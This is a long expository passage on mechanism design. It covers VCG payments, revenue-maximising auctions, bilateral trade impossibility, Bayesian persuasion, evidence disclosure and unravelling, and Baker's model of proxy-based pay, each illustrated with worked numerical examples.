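Suppose a bidder values a painting at 50. If the highest rival bid is 40, an honest bid of 50 wins, and he pays 40, for a gain of 10. Bidding 45 or 90 would not change the price, and bidding less than 40 would lose him the painting. If the highest rival bid is 60, an honest bid loses, and he could win only by paying 60 for something worth 50 to him. So honesty is best whatever the others bid. Vickrey adds that charging the third-highest bid would work less well, because bidders would then bid more than the item is worth to them and risk paying too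 much.

Vickrey's argument assumes that bidders do not collude. It also assumes that the seller is honest, because he could submit a false bid just below the highest one. Vickrey suggested that a trustworthy third party hold all the bids and deliver them to the seller together.

### The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payment

Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves extended the idea to decisions that affect everyone. In the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) scheme, the designer chooses the outcome with the highest total reported value. Each agent pays for the loss her presence causes the others, which is the best total they could have had without her minus the total they get from the chosen outcome.

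Suppose three residents have to decide on a public project. After their fixed shares of the cost, it is worth +4 to Ann, +3 to Ben and −5 to Cath. The total is +2, so the council builds it.

| Resident | Net value | Others' total if the council builds | Others' best total without her or him | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | +4 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| Ben | +3 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cath | −5 | +7 | +7 | 0 |

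Without Ann, the council would not build, and Ben and Cath together would be better off by 2, so Ann pays 2. By the same reasoning, Ben pays 1. Cath pays nothing because her report does not change the decision. She could stop the project only by reporting less than −7, and she would then pay 7 to avoid a loss of 5.

Honesty is a dominant strategy for Ann. Her payoff is her own value for the outcome, plus the others' reported values for it, minus an amount she can't affect. The council chooses the outcome that maximises total reported value, so if she is honest, it also maximises her payoff. The designer may add to her payment any amount that doesn't depend on her report. Economists call all the resulting schemes Groves schemes.

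Being truthful does not make the scheme fair or secure. Cath loses 5 and receives no compensation, so she would not join voluntarily if staying out protected her from the project. Residents may also have to pay when the council builds nothing. If the project were instead worth −4 to Ann, −3 to Ben and +5 to Cath, the council would reject it, and Ann and Ben would still pay 2 and 1 respectively for preventing something Cath wanted. Fryxell criticises Clarke's version for this and proposes one with cost shares that avoids it.

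Collusion is a worse problem. If Ann and Ben both claimed +100, either claim would be enough to get the project approved without the other, so neither of them would pay anything. They could do this even if the project were worth only 1 to each, and Cath would still lose 5.

### Truthful schemes with different goals

The VCG scheme serves a principal who wants to maximise the total value to the agents, but other principals have different goals, such as revenue. Suppose a seller owns a good that is worthless to him and faces one buyer, whose value for it is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. At a price p, she buys with probability 1 − p. The seller's expected revenue is p(1 − p), and the buyer's expected payoff, her information rent, is (1 − p)²/2.

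| Price | Revenue | Information rent | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1/4 | 3/16 | 9/32 | 15/32 |
| 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 3/8 |

Giving the good away produces the most surplus, and a price of 1/2 produces the most revenue. Both schemes are truthful. If the seller asks the buyer for her value and sells at the set price whenever her answer is higher, the buyer has no reason to lie at any of these prices. Compared with giving the good away, a price of 1/2 gains the seller 1/4 and loses the buyer 3/8. The difference of 1/8 is lost because buyers who value the good at less than 1/2 go without it.

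Could a cleverer scheme, such as haggling or a lottery, earn more than 1/4? The payment formula shows that it could not. A chance Q(s) of selling to type s adds to the rent of every higher type, and these make up a share 1 − s of buyers. The average rent is therefore ∫(1 − s)Q(s) ds, even if the lowest type gets nothing. Subtracting this from the total surplus, ∫sQ(s) ds, leaves a revenue of

∫₀¹ (2s − 1)Q(s) ds.

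The seller does best by selling to exactly the types for which 2s − 1 is positive, and a price of 1/2 does this. For other distributions, with density f and cumulative distribution F, Myerson replaces 2s − 1 with s − (1 − F(s))/f(s), now usually called the virtual value.

With several bidders, a seller who wants to maximise revenue sells to the one with the highest virtual value, who may not value the object most. Suppose bidder A's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, and bidder B's anywhere between 0 and 60. If A values the object at 65 and B at 50, their virtual values are 2(65) − 100 = 30 and 2(50) − 60 = 40, so B wins. Favouring B, the weaker bidder, discourages A from understating a high value.

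The right price depends on V. Suppose the seller is a government that cares about total surplus, but each unit of revenue also prevents 0.3 units of economic damage from taxes. The best price is then about 0.19, well below the revenue-maximising price of 1/2. If the government rewarded its sales office for revenue, the office would set the price at 1/2, even though buyers would still report truthfully.

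Honest reports also don't show whether the seller has misjudged the market. Myerson points out that his auction remains truthful even if the seller is wrong about the distribution of values. If values actually run only from 0 to 0.6, the seller earns 0.083 on average at a price of 1/2 and would earn 0.15 at a price of 0.3, but buyers report honestly at either price.

Information rents depend heavily on agents' types being independent. In Myerson's example, two bidders each value an object at 10 or 100, and each has a two-thirds chance of having the same value as the other. The seller charges a high bidder 100 for the object. He also makes any bidder who claims 10 accept a bet, in which the bidder pays 30 if the other claims 100 and receives 15 if the other claims 10. The bet costs an honest low bidder nothing on average. A high bidder who lies expects to lose 15 on it, which cancels what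 he would gain by getting the object cheaply. The seller earns 70 on average, the entire value of the object, and the bidders keep no rent. However, this auction has a second equilibrium, in which both bidders always claim 10. Also, if the seller can never pay money to bidders, his best expected revenue falls to 66.7.

### Voting without payments

Economists had found enough obstacles to efficient, truthful schemes that Ledyard, in *Incentive compatibility and incomplete information* (1978), conjectured that designing one for group decisions was almost impossible. But each of these negative results depends on particular assumptions, and a designer can often choose which assumption to drop.

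The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem covers decisions without payments. Suppose that at least three options can win, voters may rank them in any order, and the rule does not use chance. If honesty is a dominant strategy, the rule must be a dictatorship that always picks the same voter's favourite.

The theorem does not apply to the two-candidate election from the first section. With more options, a designer can look for questions on which preferences have a simpler structure. Suppose five councillors want a library to open for 20, 30, 50, 80 and 90 hours a month, and each prefers a figure closer to her own. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. If the council adopts the median, 50, the councillor who wants 80 can change the result only by naming a figure below 50, which would move it further from what she wants. The designer gives up any guarantee of efficiency, because the median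 doesn't reflect how much people care. Three councillors who slightly preferred 50 would outvote two who strongly preferred 90.

Random voting rules are another option, though a limited one. As Vincent Conitzer's dissertation explains, Gibbard later showed that every truthful random voting rule is a mixture of rules in which only one voter matters and rules in which only two options can win. For example, a council could follow one ballot drawn at random. Every voter would then have a reason to be honest, but the council might adopt something that all the other voters hated.

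### Efficient decisions and the money left over

Payments make efficient decisions possible if preferences are quasi-linear, but they create a budget problem. Laffont and Green (1977), in *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, proved that if agents can have any valuations, Groves schemes are the only ones that always choose efficiently and make honesty a dominant strategy. Holmström (1979), in *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains*, showed that the result still holds if the designer can rule out many valuations, as long as any permitted valuation can change smoothly into any other without leaving the permitted set. Every convex set of valuations meets this condition. A designer who wants both properties therefore has to use a Groves scheme, in which payments generally do not sum to zero.

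In the project example, the council collects 3 from Ann and Ben beyond the cost of the project. It cannot return the money in equal shares, because Cath could then gain by lying. Her share would be 1 if she honestly reported −5. If she reported −6 instead, the council would still build, but Ann would pay 3 and Ben would pay 2, so Cath's share would rise to 1.67.

The council could burn the money or give it to outsiders, which preserves honesty but costs the residents 3. In some settings the council can return part of the money and still preserve honesty. Conitzer describes a scheme by Ruggiero Cavallo for auctioning one item among n bidders. Each bidder receives 1/n of the second-highest bid among the others, so no bidder can affect her own rebate. With bids of 10, 8 and 5, the winner pays 8 and the three rebates total 6, so only 2 is left over.

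A designer who settles for Bayesian incentive compatibility can balance the budget. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet's scheme pays each agent the total value that the others can expect, given her report alone. The others can share the cost of this payment without affecting their own incentives, because their reports don't change its size. But like other Bayesian schemes, it depends on agents' beliefs. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that some agents would refuse to take part once they knew their types, so the scheme works only if participation is compulsory.

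George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed that if everyone must agree to a public project, the chance of funding it tends to zero as the number of agents grows. The Academy suggests that this may partly explain why English villages drained marshes and enclosed fields much earlier than French villages, which required unanimity.

### Trade between two people

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, studied a single sale in which participation is voluntary, the designer has no outside money, and the buyer and seller each know only their own value for the object. They showed that if the values are independent, their possible ranges overlap, and every value within each range is possible, no incentive-compatible scheme leads to trade exactly when the buyer values the object more. The result holds even if the scheme only has to be Bayesian incentive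 compatible.

Under the VCG scheme, the buyer pays the seller's reported value and the seller receives the buyer's, so a mediator has to cover the difference. If the seller values the object at 0.3 and the buyer at 0.8, she collects 0.3 and pays out 0.8, losing 0.5, which is the whole gain from the trade. If both values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, she loses 1/6 on average. By the payment formula, any other efficient and truthful scheme gives each type the same expected payoff, apart from a constant. She can't reduce that constant, because a buyer with a value of 0 and a seller with a value of 1 already get nothing. Efficient and truthful trade therefore requires an average subsidy of at least 1/6.

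Without a subsidy, the traders must give up some worthwhile trades. Myerson and Satterthwaite found that in this case the best scheme allows trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. The traders can achieve this if each names a price and they trade at the average of the two when the buyer's is higher. In one equilibrium, a seller with value w asks for 2w/3 + 1/4, and a buyer with value v offers 2v/3 + 1/12. They miss 44 per cent of the trades that would benefit them both, but these are the least valuable, so they still get 84 per cent of the possible gains.

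The impossibility can disappear when the theorem's assumptions don't hold. If the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade. But having only two possible values each doesn't always make efficient trade possible, as the earlier example with values of 0 or 80 and 20 or 100 shows. Garratt and Pycia show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that the impossibility also depends on quasi-linear preferences. Two traders can reach an efficient agreement if they are sufficiently averse to risk, or if their wealth affects their valuations strongly enough. Adding traders also helps. Gresik and Satterthwaite observe that in a very large market no trader can affect the price, so each one reveals his true value.

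The theorem also implies that, as the Academy points out, private information may prevent the new owner of a privatised asset from selling it to someone who values it more. This undermines a common defence of careless privatisation, which assumes that such a sale will happen. A government that wants the asset to go to whoever values it most therefore has to choose the first owner carefully, and in some cases joint ownership would be better than giving it to either party alone.

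## Deciding what information each party discloses

Whether honesty is an agent's best choice depends on what he knows when he chooses. If he learns something before he reports, a scheme can stop being incentive compatible even if its rules and payments don't change. So a designer has to decide what agents may find out as well as how to pay them, and the agents decide what to disclose to her.

### Letting one agent see another's report

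In Myerson's trading plan, an eager seller, who values the object at 0, reports honestly only because he does not know whether the buyer has reported 20 or 100. If both traders are eager, they trade at 50. If only one is eager, they trade with probability 5/6, at a price that gives the eager trader a gain of 20. The table shows the buyer's two possible reports separately.

| Buyer's report | Eager seller's profit if honest | Profit if he claims 80 | Gain from honesty |
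|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16.7 | 0 | +16.7 |
| 100 | 50 | 66.7 | −16.7 |

If the seller thinks the two reports are equally likely, the expected gain and loss from lying cancel. If he knows that the buyer reported 100, only the second row matters to him, and he lies. A rumour that the buyer is eager could also be enough to make him lie. If he thinks the buyer is eager with probability β, honesty is at least as profitable as lying only if (1 − β)(16.7) ≥ β(16.7), which fails when β exceeds 1/2.

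To repair the plan, the mediator has to make honesty optimal in each row. Let q again be the chance of trade when only one trader is eager, and y the eager trader's gain. The first row requires only that qy be at least zero. The second requires

50 ≥ q(100 − y).

The reluctant trader won't accept a y above 20, so q can be at most 50/80 = 5/8. The probability that exactly one trader is eager is 1/2, so the chance of missing a worthwhile trade is (1 − q)/2, which rises from 1/12 to 3/16.

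Changing the price p between two eager traders would not recover any of the lost trade. The seller's constraint is p ≥ 80q₁, where q₁ is the chance of trade when only the buyer is eager. The buyer's is 100 − p ≥ 80q₂, where q₂ is the chance when only the seller is. Adding them gives q₁ + q₂ ≤ 5/4, so q₁ and q₂ still average at most 5/8. The mediator can do better only if she has outside money, as in the dominant-strategy version described earlier, or if only one trader can see the other's report. If that trader is the seller, the mediator can hold the chance of a missed trade to 1/8. She sets the price between eager traders at 80, always allows trade at 80 when only the buyer is eager, and allows trade at 20 half the time when only the seller is.

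Leaving the plan unchanged would be worse. Suppose the buyer knows that the seller will see her report. If she truthfully reports a value of 100, he will claim 80 whatever his value, and she will gain 16.7 on average. If she claims 20, an eager seller will truthfully report that he is eager, and she will gain 33.3. She therefore always claims 20, and the traders miss a worthwhile trade one time in three. An eager seller's expected profit falls from 33.3 to 16.7, so he would be better off if he could not see the report.

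The same thing happens in any scheme that relies on averages. Each fact an agent learns about the others' reports splits one constraint into several, all of which have to hold. A designer using a Bayesian scheme should therefore collect all the reports before showing any of them to anyone.

### When the designer does not know what agents believe

Keeping reports sealed does not control what agents already believe about each other. Bergemann and Morris (2012), in *An Introduction into Robust Mechanism Design*, argue that many theoretically optimal mechanisms go unused because they depend on details a designer will not have. They begin with Robert Wilson's 1987 complaint about game theory. Wilson found it useful for working out the consequences of trading rules that everyone knows, but wrote that it also tends to assume everyone knows one agent's probability assessments about another.

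The auction with bets in the previous section depends on that assumption. The seller could take the bidders' entire surplus only because each low bidder thought the other had a two-thirds chance of being low too. A low bidder who thought the odds were even would expect to lose 7.5 on his bet and would stay away. Bergemann and Morris credit Zvika Neeman with the general point that a seller cannot extract the full surplus in this way unless an agent's beliefs about the others correspond one-to-one with his own valuation.

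Bids in ordinary auctions can also depend on beliefs about rivals. In the earlier example where the winner pays his own bid and each bidder offers half his value, a bidder who values the object at 0.8 bids 0.4. If he hears that his rival's value is about 0.3, and expects the rival to bid half of that, he will bid only slightly more than 0.15. In a second-price auction he would bid 0.8 with or without this information. Hanming Fang and Morris studied bidders who each have a noisy signal of the other's value, and found that the two auctions no longer raise the same revenue and that neither always raises more.

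A designer who does not know what agents believe can use the ex post condition. Bergemann and Morris proved the converse result mentioned earlier in *Robust mechanism design* (2005), and it implies that in many settings she loses nothing by doing so.

The argument is strong when beliefs could be almost anything, but it proves less when the designer knows something about them. In the trading plan, a seller who believes the buyer is eager with probability β is honest if

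q ≤ 50β/(100β − 20)

whenever β is above 0.2. If the mediator is sure that neither trader's β exceeds 0.6, she can set q at 0.75 instead of 0.625. She then misses one worthwhile trade in eight encounters, compared with three in sixteen under the ex post condition. An organiser who has run the same market for years may know enough to do this, while one who is opening a new market probably doesn't.

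### Choosing what to reveal when the rules are fixed

Sometimes the designer cannot change the rules or the payments and can influence agents only by what she tells them. Economists call this information design. Bergemann and Morris's *Information Design* (2019) sets out the order of events. The designer commits to a rule for sending messages before she learns the state of the world. Nature then determines the state, the agents receive their messages, and they act.

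As with the revelation principle, the designer may as well send recommendations that agents will obey. Let ψ(θ) be the prior probability of state θ, σ(a | θ) the chance that she recommends action a in that state, and u(a, θ) the agent's payoff. With one agent who has no other information, the obedience constraint is

Σ ψ(θ) σ(a | θ) [u(a, θ) − u(a′, θ)] ≥ 0

for every recommended action a and alternative a′, where the sum runs over the states.

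*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the best-known example. A judge will convict a defendant if the chance of guilt is at least 50 per cent. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge and the prosecutor both initially put the chance of guilt at 30 per cent. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, including which forensic tests to run and which witnesses to call, and the law requires him to report the full result.

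Suppose the investigation always produces damaging evidence against a guilty defendant and does so with probability x against an innocent one. The judge convicts on that evidence only if 0.3 ≥ 0.7x, which requires x to be at most 3/7. At that limit, damaging evidence appears in 0.3 + 0.7(3/7) = 60 per cent of cases, and the judge convicts in all of them. The table shows what happens to 100 defendants, 30 of them guilty.

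| Investigation | Guilty convicted | Innocent convicted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Reveals everything | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| Prosecutor's best choice | 30 | 30 | 70 |

The judge knows exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation and reasons correctly, yet she convicts twice as many people as are guilty. The chance of guilt is 50 per cent after damaging evidence and zero after clean evidence. Weighted by their probabilities, these beliefs average to the prior of 0.3 (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0), as rational updating requires. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that rational updating imposes no other restriction, so a designer can produce any set of beliefs that averages to the prior.

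"Bayesian Persuasion" also gives a graphical way to find the best investigation. The prosecutor's payoff, plotted against the judge's belief in guilt, is 0 below a belief of 0.5 and 1 from there on. The lowest concave curve that is nowhere below this plot rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 at a belief of 0.5, then stays flat. Its height at the prior of 0.3 is 0.6, the highest expected payoff any investigation can give the prosecutor. A sender does best to reveal nothing if his payoff is concave in the receiver's belief, and everything if it is convex.

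If a justice ministry rewarded prosecutors for convictions, this investigation would raise its proxy, the conviction rate, from 30 per cent under full disclosure to 60 per cent. The judge is obedient and the prosecutor reports all his results, but the 100 defendants receive no more correct verdicts than if nobody had investigated. A rule against hiding results would not help, because the prosecutor hides none. The ministry would have to take the choice of tests away from him, or the judge would have to demand more certainty before convicting. A judge who considered a wrongful conviction nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal would convict only if the chance of guilt were at least 90 per cent, so the prosecutor could obtain convictions in at most 0.3/0.9, or 33 per cent, of cases.

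An agent with other sources of information is also harder to influence. In Bergemann and Morris's example, a government wants a firm to invest. The good and bad states are equally likely, and investment earns the firm 0.55 in the good state and loses 1 in the bad one. Without more information, the firm would not invest. The government can recommend investment in every good state and in up to 55 per cent of bad states, and the firm will still follow the recommendation. If the firm has its own signal, which is right with probability 0.8, and the government can see it, the government can induce investment in at most 31 per cent of bad states. If the signal is right with probability 0.6, the limit stays at 55 per cent, because the firm would not invest on such a weak signal alone.

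With several agents, the designer must also choose whether to inform them publicly or privately. Suppose there are two such firms without signals, and each earns an extra 0.05 if both invest. A public recommendation is best because each firm knows the other has heard it too, and each can be persuaded to invest in 63 per cent of bad states. If each instead loses 0.05 when both invest, the government should make its recommendations privately and never recommend investment to both firms in the bad state. Each then invests in 50 per cent of bad states, compared with 48 per cent under a public recommendation. These figures assume that the firms settle on the equilibrium the government wants. In the first case, a firm that expected the other to ignore the recommendation would ignore it too.

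### Evidence that an agent can withhold

The prosecutor commits to an investigation before he knows how it will turn out. Agents more often know the facts already and decide whether to disclose them. If they can prove what they know, the principal may be able to learn everything without paying for it.

Suppose a used car is equally likely to be worth 40, 60, 80 or 100. The owner knows which and can prove it with a certificate, and buyers pay what they expect the car to be worth. If no owner showed a certificate, every car would sell for 70, so the owner of a car worth 100 shows his. The rest are then worth 60 on average, so the owner of a car worth 80 shows his too. That leaves an average of 50, so the owner of a car worth 60 also shows his. Buyers can then infer that a car without a certificate is worth 40. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published this argument in 1981, and economists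 call the result unravelling.

It needs several assumptions, and a designer can check them one at a time:

- The owner cannot forge a certificate.
- Buyers know that he has one. If half of all owners have no certificate, owners of cars worth 40 or 60 can hide among them, and a car without a certificate sells for 63.
- Showing the certificate costs little. If it costs 12, the owner of a car worth 60 may prefer to sell without one for 50.
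- Buyers draw the right conclusion from silence.
- Every owner wants buyers to think his car is worth more. If some wanted a low valuation, for tax purposes perhaps, silence would be ambiguous.

An informed agent may also be able to choose a vague test instead of a certificate. *Informed Information Design* (Skreta and Koessler, 2022) studies people who already know the state when they choose how to disclose it, so the choice itself may reveal some of what they know. The paper shows that full disclosure remains an equilibrium in many such settings, including those where a seller always wants buyers to think better of the product, but it need not be the only one. Under the paper's conditions, the prosecutor's investigation can also remain an equilibrium if he already knows whether the defendant is guilty. He is certain to convict a guilty defendant under either full disclosure or the vaguer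 test, and he is more likely to convict an innocent one with the vaguer test. A principal who wants unravelling should therefore specify the form of the evidence, rather than just allow agents to provide some.

### Evidence that rules out only some lies

Evidence can help even when it does not prove an agent's exact type. *Partial Verification as a Substitute for Money* (2018) gives the condition for honesty when the designer can check some claims: for every lie, either the agent would not gain from it or the designer can detect or prevent it. Each lie she can rule out removes an incentive constraint, because the mechanism no longer has to make that lie unprofitable.

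The theatre in the previous section wanted to give spare seats to people who valued them at 5 and not to people who valued them at 20, but no charges could get people to report their values truthfully under that scheme. If only the first group can show a benefits card, the one remaining constraint is that cardholders must want to show their cards, and offering them free seats satisfies it.

Goel and Hann-Caruthers (2020), in *Project selection with partially verifiable information*, work out how much such evidence helps a principal who cannot use payments. She must choose one of several projects, and only the agent knows what each would earn her and how much he would enjoy it. If he can claim anything without proof, she can do no better on average than pick at random, provided the projects look alike to her beforehand. If he must support his claims with documents that he can hide but cannot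 forge, he can understate a project's profit but not overstate it. With two projects, her best plan is to always allow one and to allow the other only if its proven profit reaches a cutoff. The agent then picks his favourite from those allowed. He has no reason to hide evidence of high profit, because it can only give him more choice.

If the agent's tastes are unrelated to profit, the best cutoff is the average profit. With profits equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the principal then earns 0.56 on average, compared with 0.5 without evidence and 0.67 if she knew every project's profit. Goel and Hann-Caruthers find that if the two parties' payoffs are normally distributed, the cutoff falls as their interests become more alike. If the principal wants the best chance of picking the more profitable project, rather than the highest average profit, the cutoff should be the median,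 which differs from the average when a few projects earn far more than the rest.

The revelation principle can fail when agents can tell some lies but not others. *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design* (Green and Laffont, 1986) identifies when it holds and gives a counterexample with three types, which *Mechanism Design with Partially Verifiable Information* (Strausz, 2017) explains in detail. Suppose an employer has junior, intermediate and senior staff, who all want promotion, and wants to promote everyone except the juniors. A junior can produce junior or intermediate papers, an intermediate can produce intermediate or senior papers, and a senior can produce only senior papers.

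A truthful scheme would have to promote people with intermediate papers, and juniors would then produce those papers too. The employer can get what she wants by instead promoting only people with senior papers, because intermediates will produce false senior papers and juniors can't. The usual proof of the revelation principle fails here because it has a mediator send each agent's message for him. If a junior claimed to be an intermediate, the mediator would produce senior papers on his behalf, which he could never have done himself.

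Green and Laffont's condition for the principle rules this out. It requires that if one type can pass for a second, and the second can pass for a third, then the first can also pass for the third. Documents that agents can hide but not forge meet the condition, since someone who can understate a figure can understate it further. Strausz shows that the principle also holds if the scheme specifies the evidence each agent must produce as well as the outcome. Staff first state their grade without evidence, and the employer then says which papers each must produce. An intermediate can now state her grade truthfully and get her promotion by producing senior papers. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) proves a version of the principle for agents who report repeatedly and whose reports the principal can partly verify.

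When the revelation principle doesn't hold, the designer can't find the best mechanism by simply listing honesty constraints and solving them. *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (2021) proves that the problem is then NP-hard, even if there are only two outcomes and all types want the same one. This means that no known method is fast on every large case.

### Metrics the principal does not know exist

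Unravelling also depends on the principal knowing what evidence to expect. A buyer can be suspicious of a missing certificate only if he knows that such certificates exist. Workers often know of metrics that their employer has never thought of. In *Relying on the Metrics of Evaluated Agents*, Wang, Jordan and colleagues (2024) ask when workers would disclose these metrics.

In this model, a principal offers a price for a task worth b to her. When she makes the offer, the agent knows his cost, and he accepts if the price covers it. Before the offer, and before he knows the cost of the particular task, he decides whether to tell her about a metric related to his cost. If he tells her, she can observe the metric every time and set a different price for each value, so he can't reveal it only when it suits him.

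Suppose a platform gains 10 from each delivery, and a courier's cost is equally likely to be 2, 4, 8 or 8.4. Without a metric, the platform's best price is 4. The courier accepts half the jobs at that price, so the platform earns an average of 3 per job offered, compared with 1.6 at a price of 8.4. The courier earns 2 when the cost is 2 and nothing otherwise, an average of 0.5.

Now suppose the courier flags the two most expensive kinds of job, such as deliveries to buildings without a lift. The platform pays 8.4 for flagged jobs, since a price of 8 would lose half of them, and still pays 4 for the rest. The courier still gains 2 on the cheapest jobs and now gains 0.4 on those that cost him 8, so his average gain rises to 0.6. If he flagged only the cheapest jobs, such as deliveries on his way home, the platform would cut their price to 2 and still pay 4 for the others, so he would gain nothing.

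| What the platform can see | Price if flagged | Price if not | Courier's average | Platform's average | Jobs done |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flag | – | 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 50% |
| Flag for the two highest costs | 8.4 | 4 | 0.6 | 3.8 | 100% |
| Flag for the lowest cost | 2 | 4 | 0 | 3.5 | 50% |
| Noisy flag for the two highest costs | 8.4 | 4 | 1.13 | 3.05 | 88% |

Wang and colleagues prove that this pattern holds generally under certain conditions on the distribution of costs. An agent gains by revealing a metric that identifies the most expensive tasks and loses by revealing one that identifies the cheapest. In their example, a university would tell a government funder how many low-income students it admits, but not how much it expects from private donors. The result on expensive tasks also holds only if the principal's value is in a middle range. If each delivery were worth 30 to the platform,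 it would already pay 8.4 for every job, and no flag could raise the courier's pay.

In the last row of the table, the courier can add noise to the metric, making the flag accurate half the time and a coin toss the other half. A quarter of the flagged jobs are then cheap, but the platform still does best to pay 8.4 for all of them. The courier does much better than with an accurate flag, and the platform does slightly better than with no flag. The platform would lose by allowing noise here, because the courier would have revealed the accurate flag anyway. But Wang and colleagues find other cost distributions for which an agent would conceal an accurate metric and reveal a noisy one, so allowing noise benefits both sides.

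In this model, the principal never loses by having more information, but the total gain to both sides can fall. The total can rise only if more tasks get done. Flagging expensive jobs raises it from 3.5 to 4.4 because the platform starts paying enough for the courier to accept them. Flagging cheap jobs leaves the total at 3.5 and moves 0.5 from the courier to the platform.

Wang and colleagues also tried the model on a public dataset of Uber and Lyft rides in Boston from a week in late 2018. They imagined a rival company that wanted to attract Lyft's drivers and did not yet use distance to set its offers. They treated Lyft's price for a ride as the driver's cost, because the rival would have to beat it. In this data, drivers would gain by revealing distance, although its correlation with price was only about 0.36. They would gain even more from some flags that showed only whether a ride was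 longer than a set cutoff. As the theory predicts, drivers would conceal a flag that singled out the shortest rides, reveal one that singled out the longest, and prefer a noisy flag at some cutoffs in between.

This calculates what drivers would gain, using real prices, but no driver in the study made any decisions. The price in the data also only approximates what the driver receives, and real companies know about distance. The theory gives a principal better guidance on how to interpret the metrics that agents suggest. Each metric may be accurate and useful, but together they will overrepresent the reasons for paying more.

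### Buying information or letting the agent supply it

A principal who lacks information can do without it, pay for it, or hope the agent will provide it. *Harnessing Information in Incentive Design* (Velicheti, Bose and Başar, 2025) compares these choices. In its model, the principal announces how she will respond to whatever the agent does, but only the agent knows the state of the world. The agent can commit beforehand to a rule for reporting on the state, or the principal can buy a test, which costs more the more it reveals.

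In one example, the principal thinks the first of two states has a 75 per cent chance. If she learns nothing, her expected cost is 2. The agent does best to reveal the state completely, which reduces her cost to 1. If she buys a test instead, she chooses an imperfect one, because a perfect test would cost her 2 and save her only 1. Her cost, including the price of the imperfect test, is then 1.88, so she should let the agent report. But if the first state's probability were below one half, the agent would gain nothing by revealing anything, and she could not rely on him.

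Another of their examples suggests when an agent will disclose information. The principal and agent both contribute to meeting a need whose size only the agent knows. He bears the full cost of his contribution, and she gives that cost a weight of β in her calculations. If she uses a simple linear rule, he reveals the need completely when β is 1 and reveals nothing when β is 0.5. Under their formula, the dividing line is about 0.73. The agent therefore shares what he knows if the principal cares enough about the burden she will put on him. If she doesn't, she should consider buying a test. Both examples assume that the agent can commit to a reporting rule before he learns the facts. Otherwise, he may be tempted to change his report once he knows them.

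The delivery platform can apply the same reasoning when it decides what to investigate. A flag for expensive jobs is worth 0.8 per job to the platform, but it need not pay to find one, because couriers gain by mentioning it. It would have to find the flag for the cheapest jobs itself. If it already had the flag for expensive jobs, adding this one would raise its earnings from 3.8 to 4.3 per job, so it should pay up to 0.5 per job for the search. The courier's earnings would fall by the same amount, from 0.6 to 0.1, and no more deliveries would get done. A public body that wanted the greatest total benefit would therefore waste any money it spent on that search.

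## Testing whether a proxy matches the principal's value

For a proxy to be worth paying for, the agent's effort must change it in the same way as it changes V, but the proxy doesn't have to track V closely. In 1992, George Baker worked out what this requires, using a model in which a risk-neutral agent learns something about his work before deciding how hard to work.

### What extra effort does to value and to the proxy

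Suppose a charity employs a fundraiser to telephone people. V is all the money his calls eventually bring in, and P is the amount people give this month. Each morning he gets a list of names, and only he can tell what kind of list it is. He then chooses his effort e, which costs him e²/2 and adds ve to V and pe to P. The marginal effects v and p depend on the list. The charity pays him a salary plus b for each unit of P.

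One more unit of effort earns him bp and costs him e, so he chooses e = bp. The charity would like him to choose e = v, because this maximises the total surplus, ve − e²/2, and the charity can keep that surplus by adjusting his salary. It gets this ideal result, which economists call the first best, only if

bp = v for every list he can tell apart.

The charity can use b to correct for scale, for example if it records P in pence and V in pounds. But there is only one b, so after that correction a unit of effort must change P and V by the same amount, whichever list he has.

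If the condition fails, the charity does best to choose the b that maximises the average of bvp − b²p²/2, which is E[vp]/E[p²]. In units that make v and p each average 1, this is Baker's formula:

b* = (ρσ_Vσ_P + 1)/(σ_P² + 1).

Here σ_V and σ_P are the standard deviations of v and p across the lists, and ρ is the correlation between v and p. All three describe the effects of extra effort, not the totals V and P.

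Suppose there are four kinds of list.

| People on the list | Effect of effort on V (v) | Effect of effort on P (p) |
|---|---|---|
| New donors | 2 | 2 |
| Regular donors, who would otherwise give next month | 0 | 2 |
| People planning their wills | 2 | 0 |
| People who have moved away | 0 | 0 |

The best piece rate depends on which lists the fundraiser gets. In each case below, the lists are equally likely, both standard deviations are 1, and the first-best surplus is 1.

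| Lists he gets | ρ | b* | Surplus at b* | Surplus if b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New donors and people who have moved | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All four | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Regular donors and people planning wills | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

In the last case, any piece rate makes him work hard on days when he can only bring gifts forward and idle on days when he could secure a legacy.

Even a perfect correlation between v and p doesn't guarantee the first-best surplus. If v is 0 or 2 and p is 0.5 or 1.5, and they are always high together, the best piece rate is 1.2. It yields 90 per cent of the first-best surplus, because the agent works a little too hard when v is 0 and not hard enough when v is 2.

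The surplus also depends on whether the fundraiser can tell the lists apart. If he couldn't, he would respond only to the average effects, and a piece rate of 1 would yield a surplus of 1/2 in all three cases. Hiding the kind of list from him would therefore double the surplus when he gets all four lists, but halve it when he gets only new donors and people who have moved. The charity could also get a surplus of 1/2 by paying him per call, if effort always produced the same number of calls.

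### Why correlation between the totals can mislead

A designer might instead check past records for whether V and P rise and fall together. Suppose the fundraiser used to earn only a salary and put in one unit of effort every day. He got only regular donors and people planning wills, so P is useless as a basis for pay. If swings in the economy added the same random amount to both V and P each day, with a standard deviation of 10, the correlation between the totals would still be 0.98.

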